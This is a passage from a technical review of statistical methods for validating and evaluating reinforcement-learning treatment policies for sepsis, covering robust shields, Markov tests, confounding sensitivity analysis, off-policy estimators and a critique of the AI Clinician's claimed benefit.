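Intervals can also protect a shield from sampling errors in its model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes a shield from an interval MDP. The shield starts with a risk allowance, which is the permitted probability of harm. At each step, the policy proposes a treatment and a risk allowance for each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal only if the worst-case average of these allowances is no more than the current allowance. Each proposed allowance must also be at least the lowest risk that any policy could guarantee from that state.

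Suppose the allowance is 0.25, the policy proposes treatment A from the table above, and the best survival probabilities that any policy can guarantee are 0.95 from the "stable" state and 0.60 from the "worse" state. A shield that relied on estimates would permit the treatment because the estimated risk of death is 0.17, but the robust shield would block it because the worst-case risk is 0.30.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy following their shield meets the safety requirement in every model in the set. The shield is close to the least restrictive possible, so the policy can still pursue other goals within the permitted risk.

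They tested the method in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level. Shields based on point estimates often collected more reward but frequently missed the safety level when the sample size was small or moderate. The measured safety rates come from only 15 evaluation episodes for each of three random seeds, so the proof is better evidence for the robust shields than the measurements are.

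With too few samples, the method can fail to produce a shield. This happened in a slippery version of Pacman, where the intervals were so wide that no policy could meet the requirement in the worst case. ICU-Sepsis has about 13 observations per combination of state and action, near the bottom of the tested range, and the method would probably fail there in the same way if the survival requirement were demanding. A hospital would at least learn from the failure that its records can't support the claim, whereas it would get no such warning with a shield built from point estimates.

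### Comparing a policy with current practice

A hospital may care less about a new policy's worst case than about whether the policy improves on what clinicians already do. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow show in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* that a cautious test, which compares the new policy's worst case with the best case for current practice, can reject a policy that is certainly better.

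Suppose a new first dose brings 95 per cent of patients safely to the next state, while the usual dose brings 90 per cent. Both policies then use the same treatment, with a survival probability somewhere between 0.81 and 0.93. This probability is unknown but the same for both policies, so the new policy saves at least four more patients in every hundred. It still fails a test that compares its worst case, 0.95 × 0.81 = 0.77, with the best case for current practice, 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.84, because the two cases assume different survival probabilities for the same treatment.

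Petrik and colleagues therefore evaluate both policies in the same model and look for the smallest difference between them. Finding it is NP-hard, even for two fixed policies and independent rows. The problem becomes tractable if the transitions under current practice are known exactly. Their approximate method assumes this because the data usually come from current practice. In ICU-Sepsis, clinicians' usual doses have the highest counts, but with roughly 100 uses spread over dozens of next states, it would be hard to justify treating those rows as exact. Doing so would also mean the result is no longer a strict guarantee.

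The approach also suits medicine because it can keep the usual treatment in states with poor data and change it only where the model is accurate enough to show an improvement, rather than accepting or rejecting a new policy as a whole.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong number

All the guarantees from interval MDPs depend on three assumptions: the states capture everything relevant, the recorded transitions are independent samples, and the data come from the process in which the policy will act. The experiments above used data from simulated models that satisfy these assumptions by construction. They show that the statistics work when the assumptions hold, but don't test whether hospital records satisfy them.

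When the states leave out relevant information, more data can be harmful. In the earlier state that mixed patients in septic shock with others, estimated survival was 0.66 with the vasopressor and 0.74 without it, although the drug helped both groups. Survival would be 0.75 if everyone in the state received the drug and 0.65 if no one did. With the original 50 treated patients, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.51 to 0.79, which is wide enough to include the correct 0.75. With 5,000 treated and 5,000 untreated patients, the intervals narrow to about 0.65 to 0.67 with the drug and 0.73 to 0.75 without it, and both exclude the correct values. A robust optimiser would then withhold a beneficial drug, because the worst case without it (0.73) looks better than the best case with it (0.67).

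Dependence between samples makes intervals too narrow. The formulas treat each recorded transition as an independent trial, but a patient in ICU-Sepsis contributes about 13 of them and can pass through the same state several times. Suppose the 25 observations in the first example came from only five patients, and each patient had the same result every time. The evidence would then be closer to 4 successes out of 5, for which the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.28 to 0.99. The worst case would be 0.70 instead of 0.81, before any division of the error budget.

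Building the model can also introduce dependence, because clustering and gap-filling use the same records that supply the counts. An analyst could define the states with one group of patients and count transitions in another, though this would leave fewer observations for estimating the intervals.

Sampling intervals do not account for a change of hospital or treatment practice, however many patients the old records contain. Analysts can widen the intervals to cover such changes, or to allow for unmeasured confounding of a stated strength. The extra width is based on their judgement of how large those errors could be, so the 95 per cent confidence level no longer applies to the whole claim.

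## Testing the model against data it was not built from

None of the calculations so far checks the model against what happens to patients. The easiest check needs only the published table and a few summary figures from the records. Harder checks need patient-level data, or a clinical judgement about how a sensible policy would respond to a given change in a patient.

### Simulating the clinicians

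The first test is to run the clinicians' policy in the model and compare the results with the records. Choudhary and colleagues estimated that policy as the share of times clinicians gave each treatment in each state. Under it, 78 per cent of simulated patients survive, close to the 77 per cent in the records. But simulated episodes last an average of 9.22 steps, compared with 13.27 in the records, so simulated treatment ends about 16 hours too early on average.

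The pass is weak evidence, because the model was built from the same records it was compared with. If a model keeps every count from those records, simulating the clinicians' policy reproduces the recorded survival rate and average episode length exactly, even if the model is wrong in other ways. This happens because every recorded visit to a state either starts an episode or follows a recorded transition, so the recorded visit counts satisfy the equations that give the model's expected visit counts.

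A model can match the survival rate expected under the clinicians' policy and still be wrong about a drug's effect. The earlier state that mixed patients in septic shock with others is an example. In the model, the probability of survival was 0.66 with the vasopressor and 0.74 without it, although the drug helped both groups. Clinicians gave it to half the patients, so simulating their policy gives 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.70, which is also the expected survival rate among the 100 patients.

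Choudhary and colleagues do not explain the gap in length, but the same reasoning narrows down its causes. States that omit history cannot cause the gap by themselves, because they leave the average length unchanged in a model that keeps every count. The gap must come from counts that the builders removed or replaced, or from a difference in how they measured length. Any more specific explanation is an inference from the published description.

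One possible cause is the removal of about 37 of the original 750 states, in which no treatment passed the transition threshold. If the builders dropped the transitions into those states and rescaled the rest, each remaining step would be more likely to end the episode. But a removed state can have at most 25 × 20 = 500 recorded treatments, so the 37 states account for at most 8 per cent of all transitions. Losing that share would shorten the average episode by roughly one step.

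Rare doses may also contribute to the gap. The model replaces their outcomes with the average for the common doses, which shortens episodes if patients on unusual doses tended to stay in treatment longer. Lowering the threshold to 5 restores many of these doses but raises the clinicians' average only to 9.8 steps. Most of the gap remains, so the two averages may not cover the same patients or time blocks. Someone with access to the records could rebuild the table with a threshold of zero, and any remaining gap would indicate a fault in the code or the comparison.

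The gap indicates the size of the errors in the table. On average, a simulated patient has a 1/9.22 = 0.108 chance of finishing at each step, while a recorded patient has a 1/13.27 = 0.075 chance. The difference of 0.033 is more than three times the error per step that could erase the best policy's advantage. It does not necessarily change survival enough to do so, because simulated episodes can end too early and still have the right proportion of deaths.

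Comparing how many patients ever enter a given state is more informative, because the model does not automatically match the data on this and most verified properties have this form. For example, suppose 100 hypothetical patients start in a moderate condition. Ninety go straight home. The other ten develop organ failure and recover to the moderate state twice before going home. Patients leave the moderate state 120 times, 20 of them for organ failure, so the model gives organ failure a probability of 1/6 at each visit. The model reproduces the average trajectory length and the average number of visits to each state, but it predicts that 17 per cent of patients will ever have organ failure, when the true share is 10 per cent. A reviewer with the records could make this comparison for every event that Gross labelled.

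### Patients the model has not seen

In a held-out test, researchers build the model from some patients' data and compare its predictions with what happened to other patients. Testing on random patients from the same hospital reveals sampling error, and testing on patients from later years also reveals change over time. Choudhary and colleagues treat ICU-Sepsis as the ground truth, which is reasonable for a benchmark, so they did not test policies this way.

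To support a safety claim, an analyst could build two tables from separate halves of the patients, choose the policy using the first and verify it using the second. This removes the optimisation bias, though both halves would still share any confounding.

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a model with 60 states from 29,765 stays at a Michigan hospital in 2015–2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019. Loop diuretics make the body excrete salt and water, and clinicians use them when fluid builds up in the lungs. The team estimated that 6.2 per cent of the 2019 patients would die under the clinicians' earlier policy, and 6.2 per cent did die. They explain that a mismatch would have meant that clinicians had changed their behaviour or that the states failed to capture it.

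This match may also be automatic. The method reweights the 2019 patients by how well their treatment fits the policy being evaluated. Lee and colleagues report an effective sample size of 6,805 for the clinicians' policy, the same as the number of stays, which suggests that every patient had equal weight. If so, the estimate is simply the observed death rate, and the comparison could not have failed.

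Simulating the clinicians' policy in the older model, starting from the first states of the 2019 patients, would test the model against data it was not built from. Observed mortality rose from 5.2 per cent in 2015–2018 to 6.2 per cent in 2019, and with this many stays the rise is unlikely to be chance. A prediction near 6.2 per cent would suggest that mortality rose because patients arrived sicker. A prediction near 5.2 per cent would suggest that care had changed, or that the model's states do not capture what made the 2019 patients sicker.

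A model's accuracy on new patients may be weak evidence that it has learned the effects of treatment. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, trained 81 neural networks on records of 33,779 intensive-care patients to predict how three severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. They then tested the networks with the patients' actual doses, with all doses set to zero, and with the actual doses shuffled at random. The average errors differed by at most 0.1 standard deviations for SOFA and 0.05 for the other two scores. Networks trained without the doses did about as well.

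Park and colleagues suggest that clinicians' doses vary, but not enough to produce measurable differences in outcome. They also say that the networks may have failed to learn how to use the doses, or that filling gaps in the records may have made patients look more alike than they were. In each case, a small prediction error is poor evidence that a model has the effects of treatment right. The best policy's ten-point advantage in ICU-Sepsis comes entirely from these effects. Anyone who reports a model's accuracy on new patients should repeat the test with shuffled doses, because if the error does not grow, the accuracy is not evidence that the model predicts the effects of treatment correctly.

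A table of counts fails more plainly when a new patient makes a transition to which it gives probability zero. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance of this is roughly the number of next states seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 100 uses of a treatment led to 49 different states, 20 of them only once, about one new patient in five will make a transition that the model rules out.

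Data from another hospital provide a harder test, but a failure is difficult to interpret because the patients, the timing of blood tests and the care that the model leaves out may all differ. Starting the simulation from the new hospital's mix of patients removes one of these differences.

### Whether history still matters

Liu and colleagues say the main assumption of their sepsis model is the Markov assumption, that only the current state and treatment affect what comes next. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed what they believe is the first valid statistical test of this assumption for sequential decisions.

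The test makes two predictions from the current state and treatment, one of the next state and one of the previous state and treatment. If the assumption holds, the errors of the two predictions are uncorrelated:

average of (next − predicted next) × (previous − predicted previous) = 0.

In an earlier example, patients in the intermediate state survived with probability 0.7 if they had received a0 and 0.9 if they had received a1, with equal numbers of each. The forward prediction is 0.8 for everyone. The backward prediction is 0.5 if the previous treatment is scored as 1 for a0 and 0 for a1. The product of the two prediction errors averages (0.7 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = −0.05 for the a0 patients and (0.9 − 0.8) × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05 for the a1 patients. The overall average is −0.05 rather than zero, so survival depends on the previous treatment as well as the current state.

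Real states contain many measurements, so Shi and colleagues repeat the calculation for 100 random pairs of functions of the measurements and for several time gaps. They compare the largest result with what chance would produce. A machine-learning method makes both predictions, using other patients' data. If the assumption holds, the average is zero as long as one of the two predictors is accurate. The proof also assumes that clinicians choose treatments from the current state alone, which is doubtful in a hospital.

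The 2020 test was applied to eight weeks of hourly data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state contained blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the treatment was insulin. In *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi (2025) repeats the analysis alongside a newer test and judges the newer one more reliable, because the 2020 test sometimes rejects the null hypothesis too often.

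| Hours of data in the state | p-value, 2020 test | p-value, newer test | Estimated value of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.57 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.23 |

A small p-value is evidence against the assumption. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, both tests reject states that cover fewer than four hours. With the cut-off of 0.01 that Shi and colleagues used in 2020, the newer test would not reject three-hour states. A policy's value would be zero if glucose always stayed in the normal range. The four-hour policy has the best estimated value of the ten tried, but with only six patients, its lead over the two-hour policy could be chance. Its lead over the one-hour policy is much larger. Choudhary and colleagues report no test of this kind for ICU-Sepsis.

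Adding history to the state does not help if something important stays hidden. Shi and colleagues show this with a standard puzzle in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors and the player hears only unreliable noises. However many noises the state includes, earlier ones still add some information about the tiger's position. With at least 100 simulated games, the test almost always rejected states covering up to seven steps. When the state included the tiger's true position, the test rejected it about as often as chance would predict. An undiagnosed source of infection could have the same effect in a model of sepsis.

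Ye, Zhu and Zhu (2024) point out in *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* that the 2020 test cannot detect every violation, so passing it does not prove the assumption. The test averages over states, so if history raises the risk in some and lowers it in others, the products can cancel. Their measure squares the violation before averaging, which prevents the cancellation. They also object to testing one length of history after another, because the errors accumulate and even unlimited data do not guarantee the right answer. Under its assumptions, their method converges on the right length as the data grow.

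A Markov test can also miss confounding. Suppose a doctor notices a sudden change that nobody records and raises the dose, and the change affects only the next four hours. Earlier records contain no trace of the change, so the test would find no dependence on history.

A failure needs interpretation too, since a p-value does not measure how much the violation matters. With enough patients, the test will reject because of a dependence too weak to affect survival noticeably. An analyst could split the most common states by previous vasopressor dose and verify the policy again. The change in the computed survival probability would show how much that part of the history matters.

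### Changing the model on purpose

Perturbation tests alter the model and recalculate the result, without new patients. Choudhary and colleagues, for example, repeatedly removed admissible actions at random. Wherever a policy chose a removed action, the model substituted the average of the remaining actions. They found that results varied more with a transition threshold of 5.

A large spread between repeats is the warning sign. A drop in the average is not, because an optimal policy's average cannot rise when its preferred actions are removed, and every policy gives the same result once each state has only one action left. A small spread suggests that the result does not depend on a few actions, but it does not show that the other probabilities are right. If the records make vasopressors look too harmful everywhere, removing actions at random does not correct that bias.

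Resampling the patients is a better check on sampling error. An analyst draws 17,000 patients at random from the original 17,000, allowing repeats, then rebuilds the table and verifies the same policy. Doing this several hundred times shows how much the survival figure depends on which patients were in the data. Because all of a patient's steps are drawn together, the method accounts for the dependence between them. It does not remove optimisation bias, since the optimiser chose the policy using these same patients.

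The 30 versions of ICU-Sepsis built with different clustering seeds are similar, which suggests that the published version is not the result of an unusual seed. But they all use the same patients, measurements and rules, so they share any errors these introduce.

Lee and colleagues found that the definition of the states can affect the resulting policy considerably. When they used one split of the data and one set of states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5 per cent, with a wide interval of 4.9 to 10.8 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent for clinicians. Selecting over ten splits and many sets of states gave a policy with an estimated mortality of 5.7 per cent.

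Another test would be to have Gross's network choose doses at the centroids of a model built with a different seed. If the survival probability under those doses were well below that model's optimum, the network would probably have learned one set of centroids rather than a rule that works for similar patients.

### Testing the policy on altered patients

A policy can also respond wrongly to a patient in a way that its model does not show. Lactate is often very high when a dying patient moves to comfort care and clinicians stop vasopressors, so a program may learn to give less treatment as lactate rises. Ren and Liao (2026) call this "toxic mimicry" and looked for policies that do it in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. Komorowski and colleagues had excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn because of the same risk.

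The audits cover two programs trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT learns to predict the clinicians' doses and takes the previous doses as input. HCT-RL uses the patient's measurements but not the dose history, and its training combines imitation with an estimate of long-term value. Each audit changes some measurements and checks whether the doses respond as clinical guidelines suggest.

| Change to the patient | Expected response | MedDT | HCT-RL |
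|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in creatinine, a measure of kidney function | Doses hardly change | Average change 0.060 | Average change 0.032 |
| Lactate set to 15 levels, from low to extremely high | More treatment as lactate rises | Rank correlation −0.67 | Rank correlation +1.00 |
| Blood pressure lowered, alone or with rising heart rate and lactate | Vasopressor dose rises faster in the second case | Almost no difference | Rises faster |

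MedDT reduced treatment by about 15 per cent at moderate to high lactate levels, then partly reversed the cut at the most extreme levels. HCT-RL increased treatment by about 10 per cent. Yet MedDT scored better on the standard measures, with a prediction error of 0.0098 against 0.0742 and a slightly higher estimated value.

This is good evidence that standard scores can miss a dangerous response. It is weaker evidence that comfort care caused the response, because the records do not show which patients received comfort care and the two programs differ in several ways. The lactate and blood-pressure results also come from a single training run of each program.

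The audits also have weaknesses. Creatinine contributes to the SOFA score, so a program that responds to it is not necessarily wrong. Changing lactate alone can create patients who could not exist, and Ren and Liao acknowledge that they altered measurements independently. They regard the audit as a necessary screen, and a policy that passes would still need a prospective clinical study.

Ren and Liao repeated the creatinine and blood-pressure audits on MIMIC-IV, a newer database. There, MedDT gave lower vasopressor doses when heart rate and lactate worsened along with blood pressure. They call this external validation, but MIMIC-IV comes from the same Boston hospital as the earlier database.

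The lactate audit would be easy to run on Gross's network. The network might fail it, since it relies heavily on the previous fluid volume, and Ren and Liao blame MedDT's failure on its access to earlier doses. But Gross's network copied a policy optimised for survival. Death usually follows withdrawal, so such a policy should be less likely to imitate withdrawal than a program trained to predict what clinicians do.

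A computer search can help choose which altered patients to test. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) first uses Storm to check a graph of the policy's behaviour built from recorded data. If Storm finds no violation, the policy may still fail in situations the data do not cover. A search program therefore starts from the riskiest states and shifts them towards conditions that are rare in the data, running the policy to look for failures. In three simulated tasks, one of them insulin dosing, it found more violations than other search methods. The search needs an environment in which the policy can fail without harming anyone. For sepsis that means a simulator, which would itself have to pass the tests above.

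## What records of past treatment can show about a new policy

Hospital records show what happened to patients under the treatments their doctors chose. Using them to judge a different policy requires an assumption about why the doctors chose those treatments.

Suppose one state of a model contains equal numbers of mildly and severely ill patients. Doctors can tell them apart at the bedside, but nothing in the records shows which are which. A vasopressor raises survival from 0.90 to 0.95 in the mild cases and from 0.50 to 0.60 in the severe ones. Clinicians give it to 20 per cent of the mild cases and 80 per cent of the severe. Out of 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are:

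| Patients | Given the drug | Survivors | Not given the drug | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 95 | 400 | 360 |
| Severe | 400 | 240 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 335 | 500 | 410 |

The records contain only the bottom row, which gives a survival rate of 0.67 with the drug and 0.82 without it, although the drug helps both groups. If all the patients received the drug, 0.775 of them would survive, compared with 0.70 if none did. The best policy in a model built from these records withholds the drug, and model checking would give that policy a survival probability of 0.82.

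This is unmeasured confounding, because severity affects both treatment and outcome and the records do not contain it. Better states could have separated patients in septic shock from the others in the earlier example, where one state mixed them, but no choice of states can separate patients by a severity that was not recorded.

As in that example, more data only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate. With 100,000 patients, the 95 per cent interval for the drug's apparent effect on survival runs from −0.155 to −0.145, while the true effect is +0.075.

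Many things could be the hidden cause in sepsis. Zhang and colleagues list several that their glucocorticoid data may not fully capture, including clinicians' judgement, antibiotic decisions, and control of the source of infection, such as draining an abscess.

### Assuming a strength of confounding

Sensitivity analysis asks how far the answer could move if a hidden cause of a given strength existed. A common measure of strength is a number Γ (gamma), which limits how much the hidden cause can change the odds of treatment:

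1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given the state and the hidden cause) / (odds given the state alone) ≤ Γ.

In the example, the overall odds of receiving the drug are 500 to 500, or 1. They are 1/4 for mild cases and 4 for severe ones, so Γ is 4. A Γ of 1 means no unmeasured confounding.

To find survival if everyone received the drug, an analyst needs to know how the 500 untreated patients would have done with it. They may differ from the treated patients, but any kind of patient can be at most Γ times as common, or Γ times as rare, in one group as in the other. Of the treated patients, 33 per cent died. With Γ = 4, the most favourable possibility is that patients who would die despite the drug are a quarter as common among the untreated, so 8.25 per cent of the untreated would die with the drug and 91.75 per cent would survive. Survival over everyone would then be at most 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.9175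 = 0.794. The same reasoning gives the other limits.

| Assumed Γ | Survival if all receive the drug | Survival if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.820 |
| 1.5 | 0.588 to 0.725 | 0.775 to 0.850 |
| 4 | 0.419 to 0.794 | 0.550 to 0.888 |
| True values | 0.775 | 0.700 |

With Γ = 4, the ranges contain the true values and overlap, so the records do not show whether the drug helps. With Γ = 1.5, neither range would contain its true value, and an analyst would still recommend withholding the drug.

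The data cannot show what Γ is, but they can show how large it would have to be before they no longer support the conclusion. Here that value is about 1.83, where the ranges meet. Clinicians can then judge whether something they notice but do not record could nearly double the odds of giving a vasopressor. It helps to compare this with how much a recorded measurement, such as lactate, changes those odds.

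Bounds widen quickly over a course of treatment. If a hidden cause can change the odds by a factor of 1.5 at each of 13 steps, the combined factor can reach 1.5¹³, or about 195. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong and colleagues, 2020) showed that even slight confounding at every decision can badly bias an estimate, and derived useful bounds for the milder case where confounding affects only one decision. Kallus and Zhou (2020) derived bounds for processes that continue indefinitely. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) adapted a standard regression method to compute worst-case values under confounding at each step, and tried it on sepsis records.

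Robust verification can also use such ranges, for example an interval of 0.42 to 0.79 instead of the single estimate of survival with the drug. Anyone who quotes the resulting guarantee should also state the assumed Γ.

### Four ways to estimate a policy's value

Off-policy evaluation uses data produced under one policy to estimate how another would perform. Here the data come from clinicians' treatment decisions, which are called the behaviour policy. Let μ(a|s) be the probability that clinicians give treatment a in state s, and π(a|s) the probability that the new policy gives it. Let G be a patient's outcome, 1 for survival and 0 for death.

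Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Patient i has the weight

Wᵢ = the product over all steps t of π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ),

and the estimate for n patients is

(1/n) × the sum over i of Wᵢ × Gᵢ.

If a deterministic policy disagrees even once with the clinicians who treated a patient, that patient's weight is zero. If it agrees throughout, the weight is large when clinicians rarely gave that sequence of treatments, because the patient has to represent many others.

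The method needs no model of how patients respond to treatment, but it does need the correct μ. Most studies therefore estimate μ by training a classifier to imitate the clinicians. Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025) acknowledge in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that an imperfect imitation biases the weights. The error can be large. If clinicians give the policy's dose with probability 0.6 at each of 13 steps and the classifier estimates 0.5, the weight of a patient who received that dose at every step is too high by a factor of (0.6/0.5)¹³, or almost 11.

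Plain importance sampling can also produce impossible values, such as a survival probability above 1. Suppose ten patients each receive two doses, and each time clinicians have a 50% chance of choosing the new policy's dose. A patient whose doses both match the policy's has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4, and every other patient has a weight of 0. If four patients match on both doses and all four survive, the estimated survival probability is 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6.

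Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n:

(the sum of Wᵢ × Gᵢ) / (the sum of Wᵢ).

In the ten-patient example, this gives 1. The result is always an average of observed outcomes, so it stays within their range and usually varies less. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the data grow if μ is right. An error in μ cancels out only if it multiplies every patient's weight by the same factor.

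Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) takes a different route. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected outcome for a patient who receives a now and follows the new policy afterwards. Starting from a rough guess, it repeatedly fits a new function f that makes the sum over all recorded steps of

[r + Q(s′, π(s′)) − f(s, a)]²

as small as possible, where r is 1 if the step ends in survival and 0 otherwise, and Q is zero once the episode has ended. The fitted f becomes the next Q. After enough rounds, the average of Q(s, π(s)) over patients' first states is the policy's estimated value. FQE uses every patient, including those whom clinicians treated differently. It assumes that the current state contains all relevant history and that f can represent the true values. Where clinicians rarely gave a dose, f extrapolates from other patients.

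A doubly robust estimate starts from the fitted values and corrects them with weighted errors. For a single decision, it is the average over patients of

Q(s, π(s)) + [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] × [G − Q(s, a)].

For a course of treatment, the correction applies at every step, and the weights are multiplied together as before. The estimate converges on the correct value if either the weights or the fitted values are correct.

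None of the four methods detects the hidden severity in the worked example. For the policy that gives everyone the drug, each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, so importance sampling gives 2 × 335 / 1,000 = 0.67. FQE averages the treated patients' outcomes and also gives 0.67. The doubly robust correction is zero because FQE's errors on those patients average zero. If the records contained severity, the treated mild cases would have a weight of 5 and the severe ones 1.25, and the estimate would be (5 × 95 + 1.25 × 240) / 1,000 = 0.775, the true value. The doubly robust method protects against an error in either of its two fitted functions, but both can fit the records perfectly and still give a wrong estimate when the records omit severity.

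### Twenty-two patients out of 17,000

Even without confounding, records contain little information about a policy that often departs from clinicians' choices. Suppose a deterministic policy agrees with them at 60 per cent of steps, independently at each step. It would agree at all 13 steps with probability 0.6¹³, or about 0.0013, so about 22 of 17,000 patients would have received the policy's treatment throughout. If their true survival probability is 0.77, the standard error of the estimated survival rate is 9 percentage points, and a 95 per cent interval would extend about 18 points on either side. Agreement at 90 per cent of steps would leave about 4,300 patients.

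In real records, agreement with a policy at one step makes agreement at the next more likely. A stable patient who needs no drugs may match the policy at every step, while an unstable one rarely matches. More than 22 patients will therefore match, but many of them will be the least sick. Importance weights are supposed to compensate by giving much more weight to the few sick patients who match, so the estimate depends heavily on them.

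Effective sample size (ESS) measures this dependence:

ESS = (the sum of Wᵢ)² / (the sum of Wᵢ²).

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of patients when all weights are the same. If one of ten patients has a weight of 9 and the others each have a weight of 1, the ESS is 18²/90 = 3.6. A very low ESS is a reason to disregard an importance-sampling estimate, but a high ESS does not rule out confounding, because the formula includes neither outcomes nor hidden causes.

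Even small departures from clinical practice reduce the effective sample size (ESS). Suppose the ratio π/μ at each step is either 1.5 or 0.5, at random with equal probability. Over 13 steps, the ESS of a large sample falls to about one-eighteenth of the number of patients.

Mathematical guarantees for off-policy evaluation require a specified degree of overlap. Wei and colleagues assume that π/μ stays below a limit at each step, and that these limits approach 1 fast enough for their product over all steps to stay bounded. The new policy may therefore differ from the clinicians early on but must then come close to copying them. The policy in the 60 per cent example does not meet that condition, because its ratio is 1/0.6 at every matching step and the product over 13 steps is about 766.

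A model's transition threshold does not solve the problem either. In ICU-Sepsis, a treatment passes the threshold if it was used 21 times in a state, which could be only 2 per cent of the decisions in a common state. A policy that uses only such treatments can have well-estimated transition probabilities and still match almost no patient's treatment from beginning to end.

### The AI Clinician's estimated benefit

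Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI Clinician with weighted importance sampling on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals outside its training data. On a scale from −100 for certain death to +100 for certain survival, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. They reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the AI recommended.

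Ignoring the discount for delay, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8 per cent, roughly half the 16.4 per cent hospital mortality among these patients. Allowing for the discount would make the estimated mortality lower still. Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had failed. Better doses of fluids and vasopressors could conceivably halve mortality, but an estimate of that size needs unusually strong evidence.

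Comparing patients whose doses matched a policy's recommendations with patients whose doses did not adds little evidence about the policy. In the worked example, the policy that never gives the drug is harmful, yet patients whose treatment matched it survived with probability 0.82, and the others with probability 0.67. In the AI Clinician's results, mortality rose as the dose patients received moved further above or below the recommended dose. Differences in severity could also produce this pattern. Mild cases tend to need no vasopressor and receive none, so the gap between their recommended and actual doses is zero, while a large gap in either direction is possible only when one of the two doses is high. Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2018 that confounding can make ad hoc measures of this kind misleading, and that importance-sampling estimates can be too variable to trust. Adiyeke, Liu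 and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, still use the comparison as supporting evidence, with kidney injury as the outcome.

Three of the AI Clinician's five authors, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also co-wrote that 2018 critique. The same group contributed to *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman and colleagues, 2019), which advises readers to ask whether the program had access to every variable that influenced the clinicians, and how many patients effectively support the estimate. The AI Clinician's published benefit is hard to defend on either count.

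Jeter and colleagues (2019) gave a harsher critique in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built their own version of the AI Clinician using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. In most runs, a policy of giving no drugs at all had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. They argued that whatever caused this result might also explain the AI policy's high estimated value.

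In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the estimate for the zero-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and that these patients are the healthiest. They said the AI policy is different because it recommends more vasopressors on average than clinicians give. They also objected that a different model built from a fraction of the patients cannot show whether the original result is reproducible.

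The last objection is fair, but the explanation of the zero-drug result exposes a weakness in importance weighting. The weights are meant to correct for untreated patients being healthier on average. They fail to do so if almost no sick patients went untreated, or if those who did were healthier in ways the records omit. In the worked example, the zero-drug policy scores 0.82 and the clinicians 0.745, although the policy's true value is 0.70. A method that can rank a harmful policy above current practice could also overrate the AI policy. The AI policy's higher vasopressor doses rule out the simplest version of the problem, in which a policy scores well just by recommending no drugs. It would be more direct to check whether the patients with the largest weights were less sick on admission.

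The reply also contains evidence about overlap. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had given the recommended treatment in more than 5 per cent of cases, which Komorowski and colleagues present as reassurance that the system does not suggest rare decisions. In the other 237 states, clinicians chose the recommended treatment at most one time in 20. This makes a deterministic policy harder to evaluate, because a single step in one of those states removes at least 95 per cent of patients from the evidence and multiplies the weight of the rest by 20 or more.

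When asked how well their transition table fitted the data, they simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the clinicians' policy. The simulation predicted mortality of 22.47 per cent and an average length of 14.51 steps; the actual figures were 22.5 per cent and 14.42 steps. A table of counts matches such averages almost automatically, as explained earlier in the discussion of simulating clinicians, so the result does not help to validate the table's estimates of treatment effects.

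They acknowledge that weighted importance sampling may be biased, and that their bootstrap intervals may be biased too because they come from resampling the same patients. If 22 patients match a policy and all of them survive, every resample gives 100 per cent survival and the interval has no width. The narrow interquartile range around the AI policy's 84.5, from 84.3 to 87.7, is therefore weak evidence of precision.

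The critics have the better case on the main question. The estimate of 84.5 is not good evidence that the AI policy is better than clinicians, although the records do not show that it is worse. Komorowski and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept that is nowhere near ready for clinical use, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give the retrospective figures.

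### Practice in 2026

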